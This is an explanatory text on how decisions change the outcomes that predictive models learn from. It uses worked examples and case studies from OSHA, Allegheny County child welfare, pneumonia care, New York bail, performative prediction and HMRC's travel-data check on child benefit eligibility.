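If an inspection reduces injuries by the same percentage everywhere, it prevents the most injuries at the workplaces where the most are expected. With a reduction of 9%, a factory that expects 60 injuries would avoid 5.4, and one that expects 20 would avoid 1.8. The two rankings differ only if the percentage varies a lot and tends to be low where expected injuries are high. For example, if inspectors could do little about the hazard behind most of the 60 injuries, and a visit prevented only 2% of the total, the first factory would avoid 1.2 injuries and the second would be the better place to send an inspector.

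This result is encouraging for regulators because predicting injuries is easier than estimating the effects of inspections. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) argue that OSHA should use machine learning to choose its inspections. Their evidence supports a trial of either rule, but both have been tested only in simulations on past data, and employers may behave differently once they learn what makes an inspection more likely.

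The result may not hold for other agencies. Jobseekers with the worst prospects, for example, may gain less from a course than those in the middle, which the Austrian employment service assumed but did not test. The researchers could establish that ranking by risk was good enough for OSHA because the agency had chosen some of its inspections at random. OSHA could not have learned this from its injury records alone. A regulator that adopts the simpler ranking would need to keep choosing some inspections at random to find out whether it still works.

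## Handling outcomes that decisions have changed

OSHA could compare its ranking rules because it had chosen some workplaces at random. Most agencies have only the records of ordinary decisions, and those decisions often changed the outcomes that a model will learn from, a problem researchers call decision dependency. If a child-welfare office investigates a family and prevents the harm it feared, its files will show a family that came to no harm. A model trained on those files will give similar families low risk scores.

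### Recorded risk and the risk of doing nothing

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes how the problem arises in American child welfare, where agencies receive over 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. For each call, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. One outcome the agency records is re-referral, which is another call about the same child within a set period, such as six months.

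Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with an investigation and Y(0) without one. T is 1 for families the agency investigated and 0 for the others. The records have a single outcome column, Y, which contains Y(1) for investigated families and Y(0) for the rest.

A screener who wants to know which children it would be dangerous to leave alone needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an investigation. A model trained on the whole column estimates something else:

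E[Y | X] = P[T = 1 | X] × E[Y(1) | X, T = 1] + P[T = 0 | X] × E[Y(0) | X, T = 0]

This is an average of outcomes with and without an investigation, weighted by how often screeners investigated that kind of family in the past. Suppose a county receives calls about two groups of families.

| Group | Share investigated | Re-referral if investigated | Re-referral if not | Recorded re-referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
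| A | 80% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |

The recorded rate for group A is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and for group B it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. A model trained on all the records will therefore rank group B as riskier, although group A is in much more danger if the county does nothing. Group A's recorded rate is low because the county investigated most of its families. An investigation also reduces the rate more in group A, by 40 points compared with 20 in group B, so ranking by need and ranking by benefit would both put group A first.

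If each group contains 1,000 families, the county carries out 1,000 investigations and later receives 180 + 260 = 440 re-referrals. If it trusts the model and swaps the two shares, investigating 20% of group A and 80% of group B, the same number of investigations leads to 420 + 140 = 560 re-referrals. Using all 1,000 investigations on group A would have led to 100 + 300 = 400. The model behind the swap predicted the recorded rates perfectly, and a larger dataset would have reproduced them more exactly.

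None of this matters if the decision doesn't affect the outcome, as with umbrellas and rain.

### Recovering the outcome without the action

There are two standard ways to estimate E[Y(0) | X] from such records. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, which tests whether language models notice decision dependency, sets out both. The simpler one is to train only on the cases in which nobody acted:

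E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In the example, the county would keep the records of the 200 uninvestigated families in group A and the 800 in group B. Their re-referral rates are 50% and 30%, which ranks the groups correctly.

The alternative is to weight the cases. Each uninvestigated family gets a weight of 1 / P[T = 0 | X], and each investigated family gets a weight of zero. Families in group A had a 20% chance of not being investigated, so each uninvestigated family counts as five. The 100 re-referrals among 200 families then become 500 among 1,000, which again gives 50%. In group B each weight is 1.25, and 240 re-referrals become 300. Weighting helps most when a simple model has to fit all the families at once. Without weights, four-fifths of the training cases would come from group B, although it makes up only half of the calls.

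Both methods depend on two assumptions. The first, ignorability, is that among cases with the same recorded features, the decision was unrelated to what would have happened without the action. In practice, the records must contain everything that influenced both the decision and that outcome. Suppose screeners handling group A's calls could tell from a caller's voice which situations were serious, and investigated those. The 800 investigated families might then have had a re-referral rate of 70% if the county had left them alone. The true average for group A would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, but both methods would still give 50%. Nobody can detect the error from the records, because they contain no Y(0) for those 800 families.

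Overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of going without the action. Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so their files contain no such allegations that screeners left uninvestigated. No method can estimate from those files what would have happened in these cases without an investigation. Coston and colleagues point out that this is often harmless, because a decision that is already certain doesn't require a risk score.

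A further assumption, less often stated, is that acting in one case does not change the outcome of another. It is reasonable for investigations of separate families, but less so for training courses, where a jobseeker who finds work may take a job that someone else would have had.

Random assignment ensures ignorability and overlap. A county could hardly leave seriously endangered children uninvestigated for an experiment, but it might randomly assign investigations in borderline cases where experienced screeners disagree. A score is also most likely to change the decision in those cases.

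### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

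The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that kept their risk low. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and decided it was too dangerous to use because they could not see what else it had learned.

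Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. Doctors can inspect each contribution on a graph and delete a misleading term. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. But if a doctor deleted the asthma term, the model would treat patients with asthma as having average risk, when their risk without intensive care is probably well above average. To estimate that risk, the hospital would need records of similar patients who did not get intensive care, and it may have had very few.

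Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that this is a problem of accuracy, and that people who treat it as one of transparency have misdiagnosed it. Reading a model may reveal the fault, but readable and unreadable models both have it. The physician wants to know how patients would fare if they all received the same treatment, but the labels record how they fared under the treatments they got. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and attributes its persistence to a "label-matching" idea of accuracy, in which a model is accurate to the extent that its predictions agree with the labels.

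The two groups of families in the example show how misleading such a test can be. A county could use AUC, counting ties as half, to compare how well two models rank families.

| Model | AUC on recorded outcomes | AUC on outcomes without an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all records, ranks B higher | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Trained on uninvestigated families, ranks A higher | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The model that answers the screener's question appears to do worse than chance on the usual test, so a developer who chose between the models by their reported accuracy would discard the right one. Tal adds that better data tend to make the bias more pronounced, because cleaner records capture the real effect of the treatment more accurately.

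Tal proposes borrowing a method from metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists judge a clock or thermometer by what it would indicate without outside influences, which they can work out because they understand the physical causes of error. Hospitals and welfare agencies rarely have such good causal knowledge, so estimating accuracy for the decision-maker's question requires assumptions that an ordinary accuracy figure does not need. The resulting estimate is less certain, but it addresses the question the decision-maker is asking.

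### A test on child-welfare calls

Coston and colleagues applied these ideas to more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call had over 1,000 features, including the type of allegation, the screener's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved. The target variable was re-referral within six months. The researchers trained one random forest on all the calls and another only on calls that the county had not investigated. Weighting the cases did not improve the results, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible method.

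They then evaluated both models in three ways. The model trained on all calls looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes of all calls, but the two did equally well on uninvestigated calls alone. To cover the investigated calls as well, the researchers used doubly robust estimation, which starts with a model's estimate of Y(0) for every case, then corrects the average using the errors in cases where Y(0) is known, weighted as described above. For example, if a model put group A's risk at 45% but the observed rate among its 200 uninvestigated families was 50%, giving those families a weight of five would raise the estimate for the whole group to 50%. The method gives the right answer if either the model of outcomes or the model of screeners' decisions is right. On this test, the model trained on uninvestigated calls ranked cases better and was well calibrated, while the other model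 underestimated risk.

Nobody can observe Y(0), the outcome without an investigation, for a family that the county investigated, so the researchers compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, social workers decide whether to offer services and whether to place a child outside the home. If they judge risk reasonably well, the children they placed should have the highest scores and the children in uninvestigated cases the lowest. The model trained on uninvestigated calls produced this order. The model trained on all calls rated more cases high-risk among the uninvestigated than in any other group. At the county's investigation rate of about half of calls, the model trained on all calls would have missed nearly 50% of the children later placed, and the model trained on uninvestigated calls would have missed 27%. Their AUCs for predicting placement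 were 0.48 and 0.62, respectively.

These checks are persuasive about the direction of the error but not its size. They treat social workers' decisions as a guide to danger, and they still depend on ignorability. The features included the screeners' ratings, which makes ignorability more plausible here than it would be for most agencies, but a screener may also react to something in a call that is missing from the data.

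The study also found that decision dependency can distort a check for racial bias. Screeners were more likely to investigate Black families, and investigation lowered the recorded rate of re-referral. The model of risk without an investigation therefore seemed poorly calibrated by race when checked against recorded outcomes. The doubly robust estimates indicated that it was well calibrated for both Black and White families. Coston and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a school that tutors only boys because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. Everyone who gets tutoring passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise false alarms about boys, and correcting this apparent error would take tutoring away from boys who need it.

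### What Allegheny County's own tool predicts

The county's real system has a different target. Since August 2016, the county's call screeners have consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises a family's risk as a score from 1 to 20. The tool's first version combined two models and showed screeners the higher score.

| Model | In use | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Placement, Version 1 | 2016–2018 | Chance of removal from home within two years if the county investigates |
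| Re-referral, Version 1 | 2016–2018 | Chance of another call within two years if the county does not investigate |
| Placement, Version 2 | From November 2018 | Chance of court-ordered removal within two years, learned only from investigated cases |

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the development of Version 2 in their methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They started with 82,211 records of children named in calls between 2010 and 2014, and kept the 45,801 where the county had investigated. The score therefore estimates how often similar cases end in removal *after an investigation*, which is E[Y(1) | X] in the notation used here, with removal as Y. Coston and colleagues avoided this target because the county observes placements only in cases it investigates, so placement data cannot show the risk of leaving a family alone.

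The re-referral model was the part of the tool that matched the screener's question, but Vaithianathan and colleagues had good reasons to drop it. Parents in a custody dispute may call repeatedly without any child being in danger. Black children are more overrepresented in referrals than at any other stage of the process, so a model that predicts referrals tends to give them higher scores. Screeners thought many high-scoring calls did not deserve an investigation, and hospital records suggested that the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores. The developers chose a target that seemed closer to serious abuse and neglect, although it no longer matched the screener's decision. The same objections apply to Coston and colleagues' models, which estimate the right potential outcome for a rather weak proxy.

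How much the county lost depends on whether children at high risk of removal after an investigation are also the ones in most danger without it. Among children with the highest scores, they often are. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that, before the county had the tool, screeners passed over one in four of the children whom the model would have selected for investigation. Among children with such high scores, nine in ten of those not investigated were referred again within two years, and half of those investigated went into foster care. The two risks could still differ when the agency can solve a family's problem, such as a parent's need for drug treatment. An investigation might make removal unlikely for that child, who would then get a low score despite being in danger without help.

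Critics object to using removal as the target. The American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, argues that the model predicts the agency's future actions, which depend partly on the tool. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and removals usually begin with an investigation, so later labels will partly reflect earlier scores.

The county's 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions* responds to the criticism that the tool predicts the agency's own decisions. It argues that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the child-welfare system because a judge decides on removals and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. The county also keeps the score from investigators, according to a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). These safeguards should weaken the feedback loop, but they can't remove it, because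 a judge rules only on cases that reach the court.

Vaithianathan and colleagues called the worry that the score predicts the system's response valid, and tested it against records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Compared with other children, those in the high-risk category had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury, 1.46 times for an injury from abuse and 1.71 times for a suicide attempt or self-harm. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the county's own practices. The evidence was weaker for Black children. Among them, the high-risk group had 1.23 times the odds of an injury from abuse, compared with 1.60 times among non-Black children. The researchers also used cancer as a placebo, since maltreatment does not cause it, and found no clear link overall. Among non-Black children, however, those with high-risk scores had 1.68 times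 the odds of a hospital visit for cancer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), so their scores may partly reflect something other than maltreatment, such as how often a family uses services. Investigations may also have prevented some injuries, in which case the figures understate the danger to high-scoring children.

Screeners have a different complaint because, as *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes, they focus on a child's immediate safety and judge it from the details of the call, whereas foster-care entry is a proxy for long-term maltreatment. The county acknowledges this difference and once intended screeners to consider the score and the allegation separately. It added the allegation to Version 2 because screeners asked for it and because including it increased their confidence in the score.

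The strongest evidence for the tool concerns decisions. The county's 2024 review reports that, among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between the shares of Black and White children it investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. An independent evaluation by Stanford University, which the county summarised in its *Frequently-Asked Questions*, found that investigations led more often to an open case or a prompt further referral. It did not find fewer re-referrals among the children whom screeners chose not to have investigated. This is disappointing because the tool was partly meant to help choose those children safely, though the county considers re-referral an unreliable measure.

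The target remains easy to misread. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The documented target is court-ordered removal, which is a proxy for harm. A screener who takes the description literally will think a low score means a child is safe at home.

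### Outcomes that exist only for people released

Some decisions prevent the outcome from being observed. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so court files record whether people came back only for the defendants whom judges released. Lenders similarly cannot observe whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Let T be 1 if the judge detains the defendant. The label exists only when T = 0, so a developer has to train on the untreated cases. The score is a good estimate of risk for all defendants only if ignorability holds. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 40 whose families have come to court to support them, and 4 of the 40 miss their court date. The other 60 go to jail, and 30% of them would have missed court. A model trained on the released defendants would estimate a risk of 10%,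 but if the court released all 100, 22 would miss their dates. Any comparison between a judge and an algorithm has to deal with this problem, because the algorithm will recommend releasing some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows whether they would have missed court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) proposed a way around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear. Its features included the charge, criminal record and age, but not race. In their main sample of 554,689 cases, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

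Their method relies on differences between judges. Within a given court and period, cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and have the algorithm detain the 10 with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released. If 11 of the algorithm's 80 missed court and 15 of the strict judge's 80 did, the algorithm chose the 10 extra detainees better. Everyone counted in the comparison was actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess any outcomes. The method can therefore show that an algorithm would choose additional people to detain better than strict judges do, but it cannot show whether the algorithm could safely release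 people whom even lenient judges jail.

The algorithm did better than the strict judges in this comparison. The judges' mistakes were most obvious among the riskiest 1% of defendants. They released 48.5% of this group, and of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again. In a broader simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The simulation fills in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. This requires a stronger assumption than the comparison between judges, so the simulation's figures are better read as upper estimates.

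A judge who seems to predict badly may also be pursuing an aim that the target variable leaves out, a problem the researchers call omitted payoff bias. A judge might release a high-risk defendant who cares for young children or would lose a job in jail, and might detain someone who is likely to return to court but may commit a violent crime. If the target variable contains only missed court dates, these choices will look like errors. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they could measure and found that the algorithm's choices also reduced arrests for all types of crime, including violent ones. It could achieve gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. These results make it hard to explain the judges' record by concern about crime or racial equity. But the files had no measure of a defendant's family duties or of the damage that detention would do, so the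 study cannot show how much weight judges gave them or ought to give them.

A court that adopts such a tool will also learn less about the tool's effect than the simulation suggests. Liu and colleagues warn that the introduction of pretrial risk tools often coincides with wider reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the tools themselves changed. They report that over 60% of Americans live in places that use these tools.

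### Predictions that change what they predict

Once an agency starts using a model, the model's scores also begin to affect the recorded outcomes, as past decisions did. In the child-welfare example, the county followed its model and moved most investigations from group A to group B. The recorded re-referral rates then became 42% for group A and 14% for group B. If the county retrains the model on these new records, the ranking will reverse, and the county will move its investigators back to group A. After the next retraining, it will move them to group B again. Each model will describe its training data correctly, but its predictions will be wrong once the county acts on them.

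*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. In ordinary machine learning, cases come from a fixed distribution D. Here the distribution depends on the deployed model, whose settings are θ, so it becomes D(θ). The quantity to minimise is the model's average error on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

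Z is a case, including its features and outcome, and ℓ is the error on that case. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower PR after people reacted to that other model.

Suppose a lender predicts the same default rate θ for everyone and charges more interest when θ is higher. The extra interest makes repayment harder, so the actual default rate is 0.10 + 0.5θ. If the lender starts by predicting 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and then 17.5% default. The predictions keep rising towards 20%, where they match the outcome because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. At that point the forecast is accurate, but the default rate is twice the 10% it would have been with no surcharge.

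Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if the error function is well behaved and the data do not change too much in response to the model. With squared error in the lending example, the predictions settle if a one-point rise in the predicted default rate raises the actual default rate by less than one point. If it raised the actual rate by 1.5 points, the predictions would keep climbing, from 10% to 25%, then 47.5%, then 81%.

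A stable prediction can be less accurate than an unstable one. At the stable prediction of 20%, the lender's average squared error is 0.16. If it predicted zero and charged no surcharge, 10% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10. A performatively optimal model can also be objectionable, because PR measures only error. A developer could lower PR by pushing people towards outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not those outcomes are good for them. The theory shows how to choose a model when predictions have effects, but someone still has to decide which effects are desirable.

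### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Hospitals often check a model after deployment by testing whether it still predicts well. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a harmful model can pass this test. Their motivating case is radiotherapy for cancer. Fast-growing tumours tend to kill patients sooner, but they may also respond better to radiation. A hospital that reserves radiotherapy for patients with good predicted survival could therefore deny it to the people it would help most.

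Suppose the hospital has always treated everyone, and half of its patients have each type of tumour.

| Tumour | Two-year survival with radiotherapy | Without it | Predicted survival | Survival after the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The model is perfectly accurate when the hospital adopts it. Doctors then stop offering radiotherapy to anyone with predicted survival below 50%, and 30 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within two years. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.81 because patients with low scores are now more likely to die, so a team monitoring only AUC would report an improvement.

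A calibration check would reveal the change in this case, because the model predicted that 40% of these patients would survive and only 10% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result that undermines calibration as a goal. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, and the mix of patients stays the same, then average outcomes at each score cannot have changed. Using the model has neither harmed nor helped those groups of patients on average, so it has not achieved its purpose if the hospital bought it to save lives.

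A model can also lose calibration because its predictions led to better care. If doctors respond to a predicted 30% risk of death by improving care, and only 15% of those patients die, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. Retraining the model on the new records would lower the scores of such patients, and the hospital might then withdraw the care that had prevented deaths, as might have happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

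## Turning a score or a match into an action

In the radiotherapy example, doctors harmed patients by withholding treatment from everyone whose predicted survival was below 50%. If they had used the same predictions to decide whom to call in for extra scans, those patients would have kept their treatment. An output can be good enough for one action but far too weak for another. Whoever specifies the problem therefore has to decide what staff will do at each value of the output and estimate how much harm a mistake would cause.

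### When a probability is high enough

Suppose a benefits agency has a record suggesting that a family has moved abroad and lost its entitlement. Let p be the probability that the family has left. If the agency acts against a family that never left, the cost is W, for a wrongful action. If it takes no action against a family that has gone, the cost is M, for a missed case. Right decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W and the expected cost of not acting is pM, so the agency should act when

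pM > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrongful action is as bad as a missed case, the agency should act when the probability is above 50%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. The 20% threshold in the umbrella decision follows the same rule.

Child benefit in the UK is £27.05 a week for a first child, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. An agency that suspects a family has left the country could send a letter of enquiry, or stop the payment at once and enquire afterwards. The table gives illustrative costs for each option.

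| Choice | W, if the family never left | M, if the family has left | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a letter instead of doing nothing | £60 | £6,000 | 1% |
| Stop the payment now instead of writing first | £324 | £108 | 75% |

If the agency does nothing, it may go on paying for years, so a missed case is expensive. A letter takes up an hour or two of an eligible family's time and some staff time. The agency could stop the payment now, or it could write first and stop the payment four weeks later if the family can't show that it still lives in the UK. Stopping now therefore saves only four weeks' money, or £108. An eligible family will get its money back eventually but may fall behind with the rent in the meantime, and in the table that harm counts as three times the sum withheld. If the chance that the family has left is 54%, the agency should send the letter but not stop the payment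 yet.

The rule depends on several assumptions. The probability must be right for this particular family, given everything the agency knows, and an average over a mixed group may be wrong for them. Both costs must be in the same units, so somebody has to put a value on the harm of a missed rent payment, which will be greater for a family without savings. If a correct action also costs something, as an enquiry does, M is only the loss beyond that cost. The rule also applies to one case at a time, so an agency that can afford only 100 letters has to rank its cases. Finally, the action must not change the fact in question. Stopping a payment meets this condition because it does not bring a family back to Britain, but a training course does not, because it is meant to change a jobseeker's chance of work.

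Some data can justify stopping a payment immediately. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also administers child benefit. When a young person starts receiving Universal Credit in their own right, the welfare department notifies HMRC, which stops the child benefit for that person. A Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*, described these notifications as "approaching 100% effective", because they are clear evidence of a Universal Credit award rather than a sign that there might be one. HMRC closed about 3,000 child benefit awards this way in two years. Its attempt to find families who had moved abroad relied on much less direct evidence.

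### From a flight booking to a place of residence

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear from a family when a child is born and then have no contact until the child turns 16. It relied on families to report that they had moved abroad. In 2021 it began discussing with the Home Office, the interior ministry, whether travel records could identify families that had left without reporting it.

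Airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators send passengers' details to the Home Office before a journey. The records therefore show that someone intended to travel, but HMRC needed to know where the family lived. The Home Office compared the records with a list of claimants and returned a match when a claimant appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

Drawing a conclusion about residence from a match requires two inferences. The first is that the person left, which is wrong if they cancelled at the last minute. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from the Northern Irish investigative news site The Detail, describes one such case, in which a family's child had a seizure at the departure gate. The second is that a person with no recorded return is still abroad. The data at first covered only flights, so someone who flew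 out and came back by ferry could appear never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records could not establish residence by themselves and were only a starting point for enquiries.

The matches were a good starting point. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It eventually judged 2,245 of the matched claimants ineligible, about 1.1% of the sample. A match therefore raised the probability that a claimant was ineligible for this reason from roughly 1% to more than 50%.

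### Two success rates from one pilot

HMRC first removed 79 matches for reasons such as the claimant's death, leaving 4,183. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system, known as Pay As You Earn or PAYE, for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This check removed another 527, about 12% of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopping each family's payment at once and asking for proof of residence. Two success rates follow from these figures:

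2,245 / 3,656 = 61% of enquiries

2,245 / 4,183 = 54% of matches investigated

The payroll check links them. About 88% of matches survived it, and 61% of those proved ineligible, so the share for all matches is 0.88 × 61% = 54%. (This counts everyone the check removed as eligible.) In the notation of conditional probability, with L meaning that the family had lost its entitlement,

P[L | match, no UK job found] ≈ 61%, and P[L | match] ≈ 54%

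The higher figure applies only to a procedure that includes the check.

HMRC compared the 61% with a rate of 50% in its other child benefit enquiries and took the higher rate as support for stopping payments immediately. But exceeding the rate in other enquiries does not show that 61% is high enough to justify an immediate stop. At 61%, the threshold rule supports one only if stopping an eligible family's payment is less than about 1.6 times as bad as paying an ineligible family for a few more weeks. In the pilot, HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families, having expected such families to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

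The 61% may also be a little too high. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, so its count of ineligible claimants may include eligible ones who missed the letter or could not gather the documents. The IRS's no-change rate has the same weakness, because unanswered letters count as changes.

### The first rollout

Based on the pilot, HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. It began the full scheme in August 2025, after changing the procedure in three ways.

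HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the payment had stopped. The National Audit Office reports that staffing was the main reason. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, gave Parliament a more general reason, that the change would "streamline the process".

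HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to most European countries, who were probably the majority. The pilot form had 14 questions, and the new one had 73 over 14 pages. This increased the burden of each wrongful enquiry on the family, so stronger evidence is needed to justify even sending a letter.

The third change, from 12 months of travel data in the pilot to five years in the rollout, was accidental. The share of claimants with a match stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice until the rollout had started. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a man from Staines-upon-Thames who lost his payment over a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023. HMRC had no record of his return, although he had flown back to Heathrow. Some matches concerned children born after the supposed absence.

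HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and was opening more than 5,000 a week by late October. Families had a month to reply, so HMRC sped up before it could have learned the outcome of many of the early cases. Calls from claimants rose sharply in October. HMRC then stopped opening new enquiries, ran a simpler payroll check on those already open and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. By then it had stopped payments to 23,794 families.

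| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | After payments had stopped | Before the enquiry |
| When payments stop | At once | At once | After a month without a response |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% | Not available |
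| Ineligible, as a share of decided cases left after the payroll check | 61% | 51% | Almost half so far |

The National Audit Office's figures for the first rollout date from April 2026, when 3% of cases were still open. In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), put the final tally at about 9,300 ineligible families (39%) and 14,400 eligible ones. HMRC had therefore stopped payments to about 15 eligible families for every 10 ineligible ones in the rollout, compared with about 6 for every 10 in the pilot. The National Audit Office's summary gives a lower number of eligible families, "over 8000", which appears to leave out the 5,327 who also lost their payments but had them restored after the late payroll check.

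### Why the rate fell

If 61% of the 23,794 families had proved ineligible, HMRC would have found about 14,500 ineligible families. The pilot's figures imply that it would have found about 12,800 without the payroll check. HMRC found 9,300, so the missing check accounts for only part of the shortfall from 14,500.

HMRC initially attributed the rest to the telephone option, which the National Audit Office agreed had probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the families that HMRC confirmed as eligible in 2025 would have been ineligible under the pilot's rules. The pilot may have wrongly rejected families who lacked the right papers, or the rollout may have wrongly accepted families who had left, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. The late payroll check was also less strict and tended to favour the claimant, removing 22% of matches, compared with 13% of the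 same base in the pilot.

The longer travel history is another plausible cause, since it gave missing or mistaken records more chances to produce a match. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. HMRC could have found out by running the old and new procedures at the same time, each on a few hundred randomly chosen matches.

HMRC concluded that the pilot had substantially proved the worth of the travel data. But the pilot's 61% came from the whole procedure, which combined a year of flight records with a payroll check by experienced staff and a demand for documents. The rollout changed all three, so a match in 2025 was weaker evidence than one that had passed the pilot's checks, even though both came from the same Home Office system.

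Early results from the rollout were misleading in the other direction. Marks reports that only 8% of the cases closed by December 2025 were ineligible, compared with 41% by February. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, while HMRC generally took longer to confirm that a family was ineligible. In December, the scheme would therefore have looked nearly worthless. HMRC had also made recording errors. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reflects HMRC's January count of restored payments, but Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC later found its figures had included cases it never opened.

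### Families who came home through Dublin

The average also hid the fact that a match meant very little for one group. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then drive home across a border with no passport checks. The Home Office had a record of their departure but not their return. Others flew to England from Dublin, and the data showed them leaving the UK for Ireland.

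The problem had already appeared in the pilot, which flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. That 22% was far below the rate for the UK as a whole. In the rollout, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families there and found 82 (10%) ineligible. The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted* reports that an internal assessment before the rollout had called the risk of such errors "remote" and "tolerable".

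With the illustrative costs used earlier, a 10% chance is enough to justify sending a letter, because the threshold for a letter is 1%. It would justify stopping the payment at once only if a wrongful stop did less than about £12 of harm to the family. A single national success rate could not have shown this difference, and the payroll check would not have fixed the problem. In the pilot, the check missed more than two-thirds of the families who were still in the UK, including self-employed people.

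Without these 826 families, the share of ineligible claimants in the national rollout would have been about 40% instead of 39%. A fault can devastate a small group while barely changing the total, so an agency that monitors only the total is unlikely to find it.

### Writing first and stopping later

HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. It now writes to families before stopping payments and gives them a month to reply. If they don't, it stops the payment and allows another month before making a decision. It also shortened the forms and added ferry and rail journeys to the data. At first it excluded all claimants in Northern Ireland, but it later excluded only those who had travelled to Ireland, after results for the others proved similar to those in the rest of the UK.

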